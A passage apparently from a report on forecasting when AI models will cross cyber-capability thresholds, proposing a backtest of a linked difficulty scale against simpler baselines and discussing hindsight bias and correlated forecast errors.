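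The earliest warning came from tests of Astra. In August 2026, almost four months before AISI published its Zero Energy results, OpenAI announced on the basis of those tests that the model might warrant a Critical rating. A linked scale would probably have helped most before August, by suggesting that the next model could be rated Critical. Once a developer can test a new model directly, the test results are better evidence than any extrapolation.

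### A backtest for cyber forecasts

Nobody seems to have backtested a linked cyber scale by using past data to forecast when a threshold would be crossed and comparing the forecast with the actual date.

1. Choose several cutoff dates, for example every three months from January 2025.
2. At each cutoff, keep only the models, tasks and results that existed then, and refit the scale, the links and the trend from scratch.
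3. Give each unsolved task a predicted difficulty from information available at the time, such as human working time or expert scores.
4. Forecast when the best models will solve each task 50% and 80% of the time, with an 80% range for each date.
5. Compare the forecasts with what happened.

The comparison should cover the typical error in months, whether forecasts tend to be early or late, and how often the actual date falls inside the range, which should be about 80% of the time. It has to include tasks that models still cannot solve. A forecast of March 2027 for a task that remains unsolved in December 2026, for example, is right so far. Dropping such tasks would leave only those solved early and make the method look too cautious.

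The scale also has to forecast better than simpler methods to be worth the effort. One simpler method extrapolates the success rate on each test separately. Another uses human working time and a doubling rate, as AISI does. A third ignores difficulty and assumes that each new frontier model will solve the same share of the remaining tasks as the last few did. If the linked scale does no better than the third method, its difficulty estimates add nothing to the forecast.

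Some of the data already exist. According to Epoch AI, full ExploitBench runs are public for most models, so outsiders could fit each of the benchmark's 41 tasks separately. A small change in reporting would fill gaps in other records. For example, Epoch AI could not add Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower to its index because AISI had published the number of completed runs but not the average number of steps. Evaluators would also need to run stored versions of older models on tasks created after those models came out. The backtest can use these results only for cutoffs after the tasks appeared. Otherwise, it would give the forecaster information that nobody had at the time.

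The choice of tasks can also introduce hindsight. Today's test suites consist largely of tasks that evaluators kept because they were neither trivial nor impossible for recent models. A backtest on those tasks alone would favour forecasts that put the crossing at about the time it occurred. Evaluators should also backtest on the tasks they discarded and the suites they planned but never finished.

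Even a careful backtest would contain fewer independent tests than it appears to. When one model solves thirty new tasks at once, all thirty forecasts are wrong for the same reason, so together they count as little more than one test of the trend. If the record contains five separate jumps, and the forecaster's 80% ranges capture the true date only half the time, there is still a 19% chance that at least four of the five jumps will fall inside the ranges. A backtest on two years of data could expose a badly biased method, but showing that the ranges are the right width would take many more generations of models. Evaluators can start building that record now by publishing dated forecasts for tasks that no model has solved.
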